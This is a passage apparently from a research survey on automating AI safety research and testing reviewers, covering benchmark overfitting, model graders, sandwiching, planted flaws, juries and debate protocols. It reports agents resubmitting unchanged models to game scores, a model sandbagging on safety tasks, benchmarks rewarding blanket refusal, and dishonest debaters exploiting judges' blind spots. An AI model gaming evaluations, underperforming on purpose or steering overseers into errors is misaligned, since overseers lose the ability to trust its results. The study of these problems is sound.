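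Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents saw a score after every attempt and could revise their methods, while the researchers submitted a written idea they couldn't revise. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and a second attempt might have fixed that. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading companies might have done better. Starting from a human idea also gave the agents no measurable advantage, as 30 runs that did so performed about as well as 30 that didn't.

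The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upward. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the top one would on average look about eight points better than it was. The team's monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

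Results depended heavily on the choice of benchmark. When one team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that it left the model worse than before. It closed 69.4% on the hidden benchmark, so the method would have looked general to anyone who relied on that test alone.

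A larger trial on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Each of three eight-agent teams optimised for a different benchmark and improved on it, but the winning methods' average change on unseen benchmarks was close to zero. Optimising for one benchmark also rewarded models for refusing everything. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, methods that the team rejected for refusing too many harmless requests had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods it accepted.

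Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from four points in the ranking. The untrained model scored 7.5 for dishonesty, where lower is better. A method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The method near the bottom had made the model more dishonest despite a slightly positive benchmark score, and the audit detected no improvement between the middle method and the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method cut the audit score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner cut it only slightly further, to 2.1. Chen and colleagues say that eight methods are too few to show whether the benefit levels off.

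These numbers depend on human judgements. People chose the ten failures and the benchmarks for each one. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses, and checked that the answer key was right, that the test differed from the others in its set, and that bad responses showed the failure itself rather than a misunderstanding of the task. They also decided how far a method had to generalise. They regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so the hidden test for deception covers only lying under pressure.

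The 82% for deception therefore shows that training changed a small model's behaviour on several tests of lying under pressure. Whoever chose those tests has to defend the claim that they represent the dishonesty that matters in a deployed model. Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

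In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score in this trial, so Petri was no longer an independent check. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only these ten failures and doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

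### A proposed benchmark for safety research

Tasks like these could form a standard test of how well AI systems do safety research. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, frmsaul (2026) calls for a large benchmark of this kind, which nobody has yet built. It would consist of what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" tasks, whose results anyone can measure, such as making a model harder to jailbreak. Developers already have benchmarks for automating research on AI capabilities, but safety research has only small, specialised ones.

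A broad benchmark could show researchers which tasks they can delegate to which models. frmsaul hopes that AI companies would also compete to top the leaderboard. The benchmark might also reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done this on safety research tasks. A low score alone wouldn't show that a model was sandbagging, since a model that was bad at the work would also score low.

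frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and that some questions are hard to turn into numbers, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Competition for first place would also put the metrics under much more pressure than nine agents did in Wen and colleagues' study, where people had to find the hacks and disqualify them.

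### Models as graders of research

Where no benchmark exists, a model can grade the research against a rubric, as in Goel and colleagues' study. *Idea2Plan* (2025) divides the rubric for each research plan into five sections and averages the five section scores, which gives each section equal weight regardless of how many questions it has. If one section had three questions and another had ten, a question in the shorter section would count more than three times as much as one in the longer section.

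On research proposals, recent model graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on six qualities without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and a weaker model's at 0.43. For both people and models, agreement was lowest on soundness, the quality that matters most in a safety argument.

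*IdeaScientist* (2026) gives similar figures for 50 proposals. Two experts' scores correlated at 0.56, and the three best model graders correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. This comparison slightly favors the models, because averaging removes some of the noise in the human scores. If two experts correlate at r, a third expert whose scores correlate at r with each of theirs should correlate with their average at r × √(2/(1 + r)), which is 0.63 here, slightly above the best model's 0.59.

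Results vary more for finished papers. In *Review Arcade* (2026), human reviewers' scores correlated with each other at only 0.264, and the best model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.281. That model's average error was 0.65 points, compared with 0.68 for giving every paper the same score. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that agreement with human reviewers varied widely by model. On 50 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, one model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, and another's had a correlation of −0.01.

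Some measures of agreement favour a cautious grader. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared scores from models and individual human reviewers for 504 ICLR papers with the human reviewers' average. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882 and an individual human reviewer 0.835. But a grader who gives every paper a middling score will tend to land near the average. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three models used a narrower part of the scale than people did. The models' ratings separated accepted papers from rejected ones, but not ordinary accepted papers from those chosen for talks.

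Other biases are harder to see in a measure of agreement with human reviewers. Gemini gave fairly high ratings even to some rejected papers. Graders may also favour work by models from their own family, and *IdeaScientist* used a Qwen model as its main judge partly because it showed less of this bias than Claude. *Style over Substance?* warns that a model can agree with human reviewers and still respond systematically to a paper's wording.

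In *PRISM* (2026), human reviewers identified more critical flaws in papers the conference later rejected than in those it accepted, while five automated systems showed no significant difference between the two groups. The comparison somewhat favours the human reviewers, because their reviews had influenced the decisions.

Experts' scores aren't ground truth either. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even a project's eventual outcome is a poor guide to whether it should have been funded. A reasonable vaccine project can fail because of side effects nobody could have foreseen. A grader that matches experts can therefore do their job about as well as they do, but it may also repeat their mistakes.

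King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than human ones on every measure they could construct, even when the human reviews came from well-paid experts and had been judged unusually good by editors and authors. Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that one of the judges was ChatGPT, which may favour another model's review because AI systems reason in similar ways. Former editors also chose between the reviews, but Li argues that they hadn't read the papers closely enough to judge the reviews' scientific depth.

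### AI reviewers at conferences

Conferences have tried AI assistance on real submissions, usually without letting a model make decisions. At ICLR 2025, the system commented on reviews rather than papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the conference's reviews and sent feedback on vague, mistaken or unprofessional comments. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews that had adopted most of the advice, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89% of cases. Acceptance rates didn't differ significantly between papers with feedback (32.3%) and those without (30.8%).

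*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at another large conference, ICML 2026, which allowed some reviewers limited help from language models and banned it for others. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. But the two groups differed less than the organisers intended, because 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban admitted using a model. NeurIPS has designed a trial that compares unassisted reviewing with two kinds of AI assistance. Senior reviewers assess the reviews without knowing how they were produced.

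The AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review a clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the web, and cost less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews included no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

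In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in finding technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly.

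Biswas and colleagues found a similar weakness when they had a model plant 783 errors in published papers. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It found 76% of correctness errors but only 45% of those concerning significance. The stage devoted to significance had found 53% of these, so the system lost some while compiling its final review. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of errors. Another model decided whether each review had identified the planted error, so the test covers only errors that one model could invent and another could recognise.

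## How a review process can be tested when the answer is unknown

A team that asks reviewers to judge its honesty proposal can't tell from the proposal how often those reviewers are wrong, because nobody knows the correct verdict. It can test the reviewers on other material where somebody knows the answer, and it can look for warning signs in their verdicts, such as disagreement or misplaced confidence.

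### Questions that an expert can answer

In a sandwiching experiment, researchers give a non-expert judge questions that are too hard for the judge but not for an expert. Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes three parties: the non-expert, an AI system that can do the task but may not share the non-expert's aims, and an expert whose answers serve as the reference. The non-expert works with the AI system under some procedure, such as debate, and the researchers compare the outcome with the expert's answer. They hope that the non-expert's answers will be correct and that the non-expert will have good reasons to be confident in them.

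A team could test a critic this way by asking software engineers with no background in AI safety to judge fifty experiment designs. Suppose the engineers match a panel of specialists on 60% of the designs when working alone and on 75% with the critic's help, while a second panel of specialists matches the first on 85%. The critic has closed (75 − 60)/(85 − 60), or 0.6, of the gap between the engineers and the specialists. This is the same calculation as performance gap recovered, with people in place of the models.

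Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In one task, participants answered questions about a story under a time limit, with help from an unreliable chatbot. The instructions suggested that they ask it for the best arguments for and against each answer, and check its quotations against the text. They also advised resetting the chatbot several times, because it tended not to contradict itself and would build on an earlier mistake. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) summarises the result as a first proof of concept, in which participants found effective ways to get trustworthy information from an untrustworthy model.

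However, a review method can get good results for reasons unrelated to the method. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and found that the human judges had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. Carro and colleagues ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate, so that they don't credit the debate with what the judge already knew.

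A bad result may not carry over to other judges either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a suggestion by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. If that is right, a method could fail with members of the public and still work with trained researchers. This is a reason to test wide gaps in expertise, but there are few results so far. *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes an attempt to have people who had never programmed judge questions about code while AI systems argued for the right or the wrong answer. The team dropped the project in that form after two pilots.

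Sandwiching also treats the expert's answer as the truth. It can show that a novice with help reaches the expert's standard, but can't reveal a mistake that the experts share. For example, physicists in 1880 generally believed in the aether, so a panel of them would have marked doubt about it as an error.

### Research that has already finished

A team can instead test reviewers on experiments that have already been run. The reviewer reads the plan for an experiment and predicts the result or whether the conclusion will hold up, and the team compares the prediction with what happened. For AI reviewers, the result has to be newer than the model's training data.

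Bowkis and colleagues suggest several versions of this. Researchers could give an agent the meeting notes, drafts and code from the middle of a completed project and compare what it does next with what the human team did. They could also have non-experts tackle such problems with agents' help, and vary how the team is organised and reviews its work to find out which arrangements lead to the correct result. Using weaker models with older training data would make more finished projects usable, but the agent being tested would be less capable.

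Published projects are a biased sample, because teams seldom write up the ones that failed. If 80% of the experiments in a test set worked as hoped, a reviewer who always predicts success will score 80%. Someone therefore has to find failed experiments to include in the test.

The outcome may also measure something other than what the reviewer has to judge. A reviewer could predict the honesty experiment's lie rate exactly and still not notice that the design doesn't test for misleading omissions.

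### Planted flaws

A team can plant known flaws in sound proposals and check whether reviewers notice them. In the honesty proposal, for example, it might remove the neutral questions that establish what the model believes, or add "new evidence" to some of the pressure prompts.

If reviewers find all 20 of 20 planted flaws, their true miss rate could still be well above zero. The usual way to bound it is to find the miss rate m at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

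(1 − m)²⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Because the reviewers found all 20 flaws, the team can say with 95% confidence that they miss no more than about 14% of such flaws. If they had missed one, the bound would be about 22%. To lower it to 5%, they would have to find 59 out of 59, and to lower it to 1%, 299 out of 299. The calculation assumes that each flaw is a separate test. If ten of the 20 flaws are the same trick in different proposals, the evidence is much weaker than it would be with 20 different flaws.

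Reviewers also need to see proposals with no planted flaws, since someone who objects to everything will catch every flawed one. Suppose one proposal in ten is flawed, and a reviewer rejects all the flawed proposals but also 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 proposals, the reviewer rejects 10 flawed ones and 27 sound ones, so only 10 of the 37 rejections are correct.

The bound applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and small differences in how researchers plant them can greatly change the results. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) tested AI models that judge answers to questions about pictures. On one set of science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision caught every error that the researchers had planted about what a picture showed, but it scored zero when they edited the pictures instead and checked whether its verdicts changed accordingly. Researchers would need both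 tests to find this failure without wrongly concluding from it that the model ignored the pictures.

Planted flaws usually have nobody defending them, unlike flaws in a debate or consultancy. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made 14 AI judges about 13 percentage points less likely to reject it. With an explanation added, judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had themselves called "definitely incorrect" without one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks also shifted human verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. A team that plans to use debate should therefore plant flaws that a debater will try to explain away.

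Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder test, in which one group has an agent hide errors throughout a collection of papers and another group tries to find them with AI help. The hiding group can learn which errors get through, so its errors should be closer to those that would remain after training against reviewers. The exercise would also produce a catalogue of the kinds of error that each review method misses, though limited to errors that the hiding group and its agent could invent.

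### Agreement between reviewers

When nobody knows the answer, a team can at least check whether its reviewers agree. Some of the agreement may be luck, as with the NeurIPS committees. Cohen's kappa, which Goel and colleagues used to compare model graders with experts, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them accepts a paper. Take two reviewers who each accept 25% of 200 papers and who agree on 75% of them:

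| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A accepts | 25 | 25 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 25 | 125 |

Suppose two reviewers each accept 25% of the papers and agree on 75% of them. By chance, they would both accept 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the papers and both reject 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.625. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or about 0.33. This is a better guide than the 75%, because each reviewer rejects half of the papers that the other accepts. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If both reviewers accepted half of the papers and still agreed on 75%, kappa would be 0.5, so values from conferences with different acceptance rates aren't directly comparable.

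The rate at which two reviewers agree limits how accurate they can be, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right when they disagree, and either both are right or both are wrong when they agree. If they agree on 75% of the papers, their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5%.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) shows how reviewers can agree and still miss faults. It used AI models to check solutions to science problems for cases where the solution reached the right answer by a shortcut, without the reasoning the problem was supposed to test. On a sample of 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4% and Claude 25.8%, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.81. But the models tended to miss shortcuts in problems that were too hard for them. If neither model can follow a problem, both will pass the solution, and that counts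 as agreement when kappa is calculated.

Low agreement is more informative than high agreement. It shows that some of the verdicts are wrong, or that the reviewers are answering different questions. For example, one reviewer may have asked whether the honesty proposal measures lying under pressure, while the other asked whether it measures honesty. The team can fix this kind of mismatch by rewriting its instructions before it looks for better reviewers.

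### Confidence

Calibration matters for single verdicts as well as for overall safety assessments. A calibrated judge is useful even when often unsure, because the team knows which verdicts to check again.

Carro and colleagues asked human judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after reading a debate. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. Judges gave a confidence of 85 or more for 27.6% of the verdicts, and 75% of those were right. Confidence therefore helped separate better verdicts from worse ones, but a team that took a rating of 85 at face value would have trusted those verdicts too much.

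A well-calibrated judge may still be unable to tell sound proposals from unsound ones. If 70% of proposals are sound, a judge who says "70% likely to be sound" every time is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to distinguish between proposals. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability that a proposal is sound and o is 1 if the proposal turns out to be sound and 0 otherwise. The judge who always says 70% scores 0.21, and a judge with perfect foresight scores 0.

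Small probabilities are particularly hard to check. Suppose an assessor gives each of many models a 1% chance of scheming. By the same arithmetic as for planted flaws, 299 models would all have to be free of scheming to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%. Someone would also have to find out whether each model was scheming, and no developer has close to that many models with known answers.

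Some errors in confidence can be detected without an answer key. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debated copies of themselves and estimated their own chances of victory. Since the two sides are equally skilled and one of them has to win, the estimates should average 50%. If both copies estimate 70%, they are overconfident, whatever the right answer is. The researchers relied on this logic after trying a jury of AI models that was unanimous in only 38.3% of decisions. The check can expose a bad estimate, but two copies that both estimate 50% will pass it even if neither understands the subject.

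### Juries

Since a single judge makes mistakes, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the mathematics to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the first such theorem in 1785. Suppose that three judges answer a yes-or-no question independently and that each is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has the probability

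p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. For p = 0.4, the majority is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Independence also matters. If three judges are each right 70% of the time but always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one judge.

Most real panels fall somewhere between these cases. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much the average error of K judges varies from case to case, where ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

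(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

If judges' errors are independent, the variance shrinks steadily as the panel grows. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, K judges reduce the variance only as much as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 100 reduces it about as much as two independent judges. Adding judges to a panel of AI models often helps little. The best three-model panel in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single model. In 83 cases from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) where a cheaper judging model was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer 82 times.

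Errors that fall in predictable places are a bigger problem in debate, because the debaters influence which points the judge has to decide. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk about supervising AI systems that outperform people, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. Even if the judge is usually right, a debater with a weak case can win by finding one supporting claim that the judge will get wrong and making the outcome depend on it. Voudouris suggests a jury as a partial remedy. This helps if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but if they share a bias, voting can amplify the error.

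Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata develop the argument in a 2026 paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. In recursive debate, the debaters keep narrowing their dispute until the judge has only a small claim to settle. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and it argues that what matters is the judge's performance on the worst claim the debaters can reach, not on an average one.

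An average can mislead. Suppose, for example, that every juror is right 80% of the time on ordinary claims, which make up four fifths of a test, and 30% of the time on claims in a shared blind spot. The jurors' errors are otherwise independent.

| Size of jury | Right on ordinary claims | Right in the blind spot | Right on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 76% |
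| 25 | over 99.9% | 2% | 80% |

The larger jury looks better on the whole test. But if a debater can move every dispute into the blind spot, only the middle column matters, and there the jury of 25 is almost always wrong.

Reviewers of safety research could easily share such a bias. Irving notes that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and that "people love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes. Twenty-five researchers who shared this optimism would not correct one another's judgments. A jury whose members differ in training and outlook is more likely to correct the bias, though its members may be less expert. Researchers have begun to test whether mixing different judges, letting them discuss the case or giving more weight to the confident ones helps. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels made of copies of one model did no better with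 seven members than with three.

### From known answers to unknown ones

All these checks can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions with known answers. A team can record agreement and confidence for any proposal, but it needs known answers to find out how well they indicate accuracy. Trusting a verdict on a new safety question therefore means extrapolating from the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers.

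Researchers often test review processes on questions whose answers they can check. *When does debate help a weak judge?* used code and logic puzzles because a program could check the answers. The long-term interest was in harder cases such as research proposals, but if the researchers had started there, they couldn't have told whether their own labels were right. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics for the same reason. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has called for benchmarks that include tasks without a uniquely verifiable solution, such as giving research advice, but scoring those tasks would still require someone's verdicts as a reference.

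Irving has tried to state what a debate needs from its judge in a testable form. His May 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers the assumption that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution, though nobody knows which ones. In a comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε. The arithmetic of planted flaws gives a partial answer for questions with known answers, since 299 correct verdicts in a row would support an ε of 1%. But the test questions would have to come from the same distribution as the real ones, which is impossible when the real ones are safety questions that nobody has answered.

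The extrapolation is more reasonable if accuracy stays steady as questions get harder. Suppose physics undergraduates use debate to judge questions at master's, doctoral and research level. If they are right 88%, 87% and 86% of the time, it is fair to expect similar accuracy on slightly harder questions. If their accuracy falls from 88% to 78% to 61%, that expectation isn't justified, even though the method worked well at master's level.

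It also helps to know why a method works. Anyone who measured only accuracy would have mistaken the advantage that *Confirmation Bias* identified for a success of the method. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers have paid strikingly little attention to the cognitive and social side of the human judgements that alignment relies on. A team that knew which kinds of claim mislead its reviewers could test those directly by training debaters to exploit them.

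The test conditions should also resemble real use. Planted flaws are a better test when reviewers come across them in ordinary work without warning, because reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully. AI reviewers that recognise a test may do the same.

Reviewers who have done well on tests like these might reasonably be trusted to judge another honesty experiment on a similar model. A verdict that a system more capable than any expert has no hidden goal is much further from what the tests cover. Experts wrote the answer keys, so none of the questions came from a field the AI system understood better than they did.

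## What the theory of debate proves and what it assumes about the judge

To deal with unknown answers, theorists instead specify a review procedure, make assumptions about the judge and the debaters, and prove which answers win. The proof applies even to questions nobody has answered, as long as the assumptions hold for them.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the original game. Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge picks the debater that gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards each debater for winning. After training, the developer can ask for an answer without running a debate.

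In this zero-sum game, one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting a false statement pass. Rewarding both debaters for honesty would remove that pressure, and they could collude on a consistent lie because the judge has no independent way to recognise honesty. Both debaters may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either to defend a falsehood, but experimenters often assign one side the wrong answer.

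The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some judges and questions but not others. If it holds, they expect honesty to be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could win more often by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose one debater says the honesty experiment would count lies correctly, and the other says it wouldn't, because some of the pressure prompts cite new evidence and a model that contradicts its earlier answer may have changed its mind. The first replies that the script repeats the neutral question at the end of each conversation and drops the case if the answer has changed. The second says the script does this for only one of the two prompt files, and the first insists it does so for both. The judge can open the script and see which files it reads, which takes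 a minute and requires no knowledge of honesty research.

By moving on to the script, the second debater accepted that repeating the question would solve the problem. A debater that switches from one line of argument to another loses, so a debate follows a single path through a tree of possible arguments. If every claim rests on four others and the tree has five levels below the original claim, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 claims at the bottom, and the judge looks at one. The judge's finding on that claim is good evidence about the other 1,023 only if the second debater raised its strongest objection at every step.

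### What a quick judge can decide

To find out which questions such a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

On its own, the judge H can answer only questions whose answers are easy to compute. With one helper, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as a sudoku that the helper has solved. With two debaters and a question q, the first debater wins if there is a statement x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every reply y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play decides every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with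 a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. Computer scientists believe that this class is far larger than the class of problems whose answers are easy to check.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are 169. It must split the total by range, and it claims 95 primes up to 500 and 74 above. The true numbers are 95 and 73, so the honest debater points to the upper half. The dishonest debater must then split that half, and the honest one again points to the part with the error. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For primes up to 2³⁰⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, the debate would take about 300 rounds.

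The honest debater wins only because it knows the right count for each half. If it had to guess, it would follow the error through all ten rounds once in 1,024 attempts, and the dishonest debater would nearly always win. The theorem shows what a weak judge can decide with perfect debaters, not that training will produce them. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies. In their one experiment, an image classifier saw only six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the debaters searched for the best moves with full access to the judge.

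They also describe how training could go wrong. Both debaters might become honest and then forget how to expose lies, because there are none left to expose. One could then go back to lying and win for a while.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit its opponent's limits. Suppose it defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, of which 999 are true. Its opponent has good reason to think the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong. If the judge has time to check one step and the opponent picks it at random, the opponent wins one debate in 1,000. The judge can't accept "one of these steps must be wrong" as a reply, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long argument that is correct.

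Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano drew attention to this difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a fast test that can show a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that 8,633, which is 89 × 97, is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 50 and none from 51 to 8,632. With a number this small, the opponent finds 89 and wins. With a suitable 600-digit number, both debaters can run the test and know that a factor exists, but neither can find it. Dividing the range further doesn't help, because they still can't tell which smaller range contains a factor.

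The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where its own mistake is. The problem also arose in early experiments, though no one had designed them to produce it. A long argument that a model has no hidden goal could have the same structure. The challenger could have good evidence of the goal but be unable to say which step of the argument fails.

### Writing out the whole argument

The protocols that followed give the debaters different jobs. A defender proposes an answer and supports it, and a challenger looks for faults. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces doubly-efficient debate, in which the defender writes out its complete argument at the start. The challenger reads all of it and points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that point. The defender can no longer hide a flaw in a 1,000-step argument, because the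 challenger can examine every step.

Doubly-efficient debate is so named because it is efficient in two ways. An honest debater needs only polynomial computing time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The proof treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question. The debaters predict its answers from what they learned in training, while the judge has to ask real people.

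The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which the debaters and the judge can question copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. A copy that hasn't seen the later debate can't adjust the meaning of an earlier statement to suit it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to judgements on which people disagree. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the defender reviews the published studies. If the defender excludes a study as flawed, it must predict what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If the challenger objects, human raters look at that one study, and the defender wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

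This version needs an extra condition, that small changes in the raters' views have only a limited effect on the final answer. If the share of raters giving each answer shifts by at most one percentage point on every question, the probability of a final "yes" may shift by at most K points. The number of human judgements grows with K². The written protocol requires 192 × (150K)² × log 100 judgements of the disputed step, which is about 20 million when K is 1. This isn't an estimate of how many would be needed in practice, because a computer-checked version of the proof has different constants and theorists rarely try to make them small. The number of judgements is "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

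The more serious limitation is that the defender has to write everything down. This might take a long appendix for the honesty proposal, but for an overall safety assessment the defender would have to justify every step of every experiment and answer any reasonable objection in advance. Some conclusions may have no written justification short enough for people to check, even if an AI system can reach them quickly.

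### Estimating instead of objecting

The prover-estimator protocol, first published in 2025, goes back to narrowing a dispute step by step but no longer requires the challenger to find the false step. The defender, here called the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The challenger, called the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.

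The prover earns a reward only if it gets the direction of the error right, and the reward is proportional to the size of the error. Before the last round, the protocol checks for errors by comparing the estimate for a claim with the estimates for its supporting subclaims. In the last round, it compares the estimate with a human judgement.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover picks one, which is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error falls to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

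Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low without using vastly more computing power. However, the bound on the extra computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof's method of constructing the estimator also needs the true answers at every step, so a developer couldn't use it and would have to hope that training finds such an estimator.

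An honest prover is sure to win if it can answer every subclaim it raises and its argument is stable. In a stable argument, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. Here ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

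Some correct arguments are unstable, meaning that tiny doubts about many steps can add up to a large doubt about the result. Mathematical proofs can have this problem because a proof fails if any step fails. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for the mathematical parts and debate for the rest.

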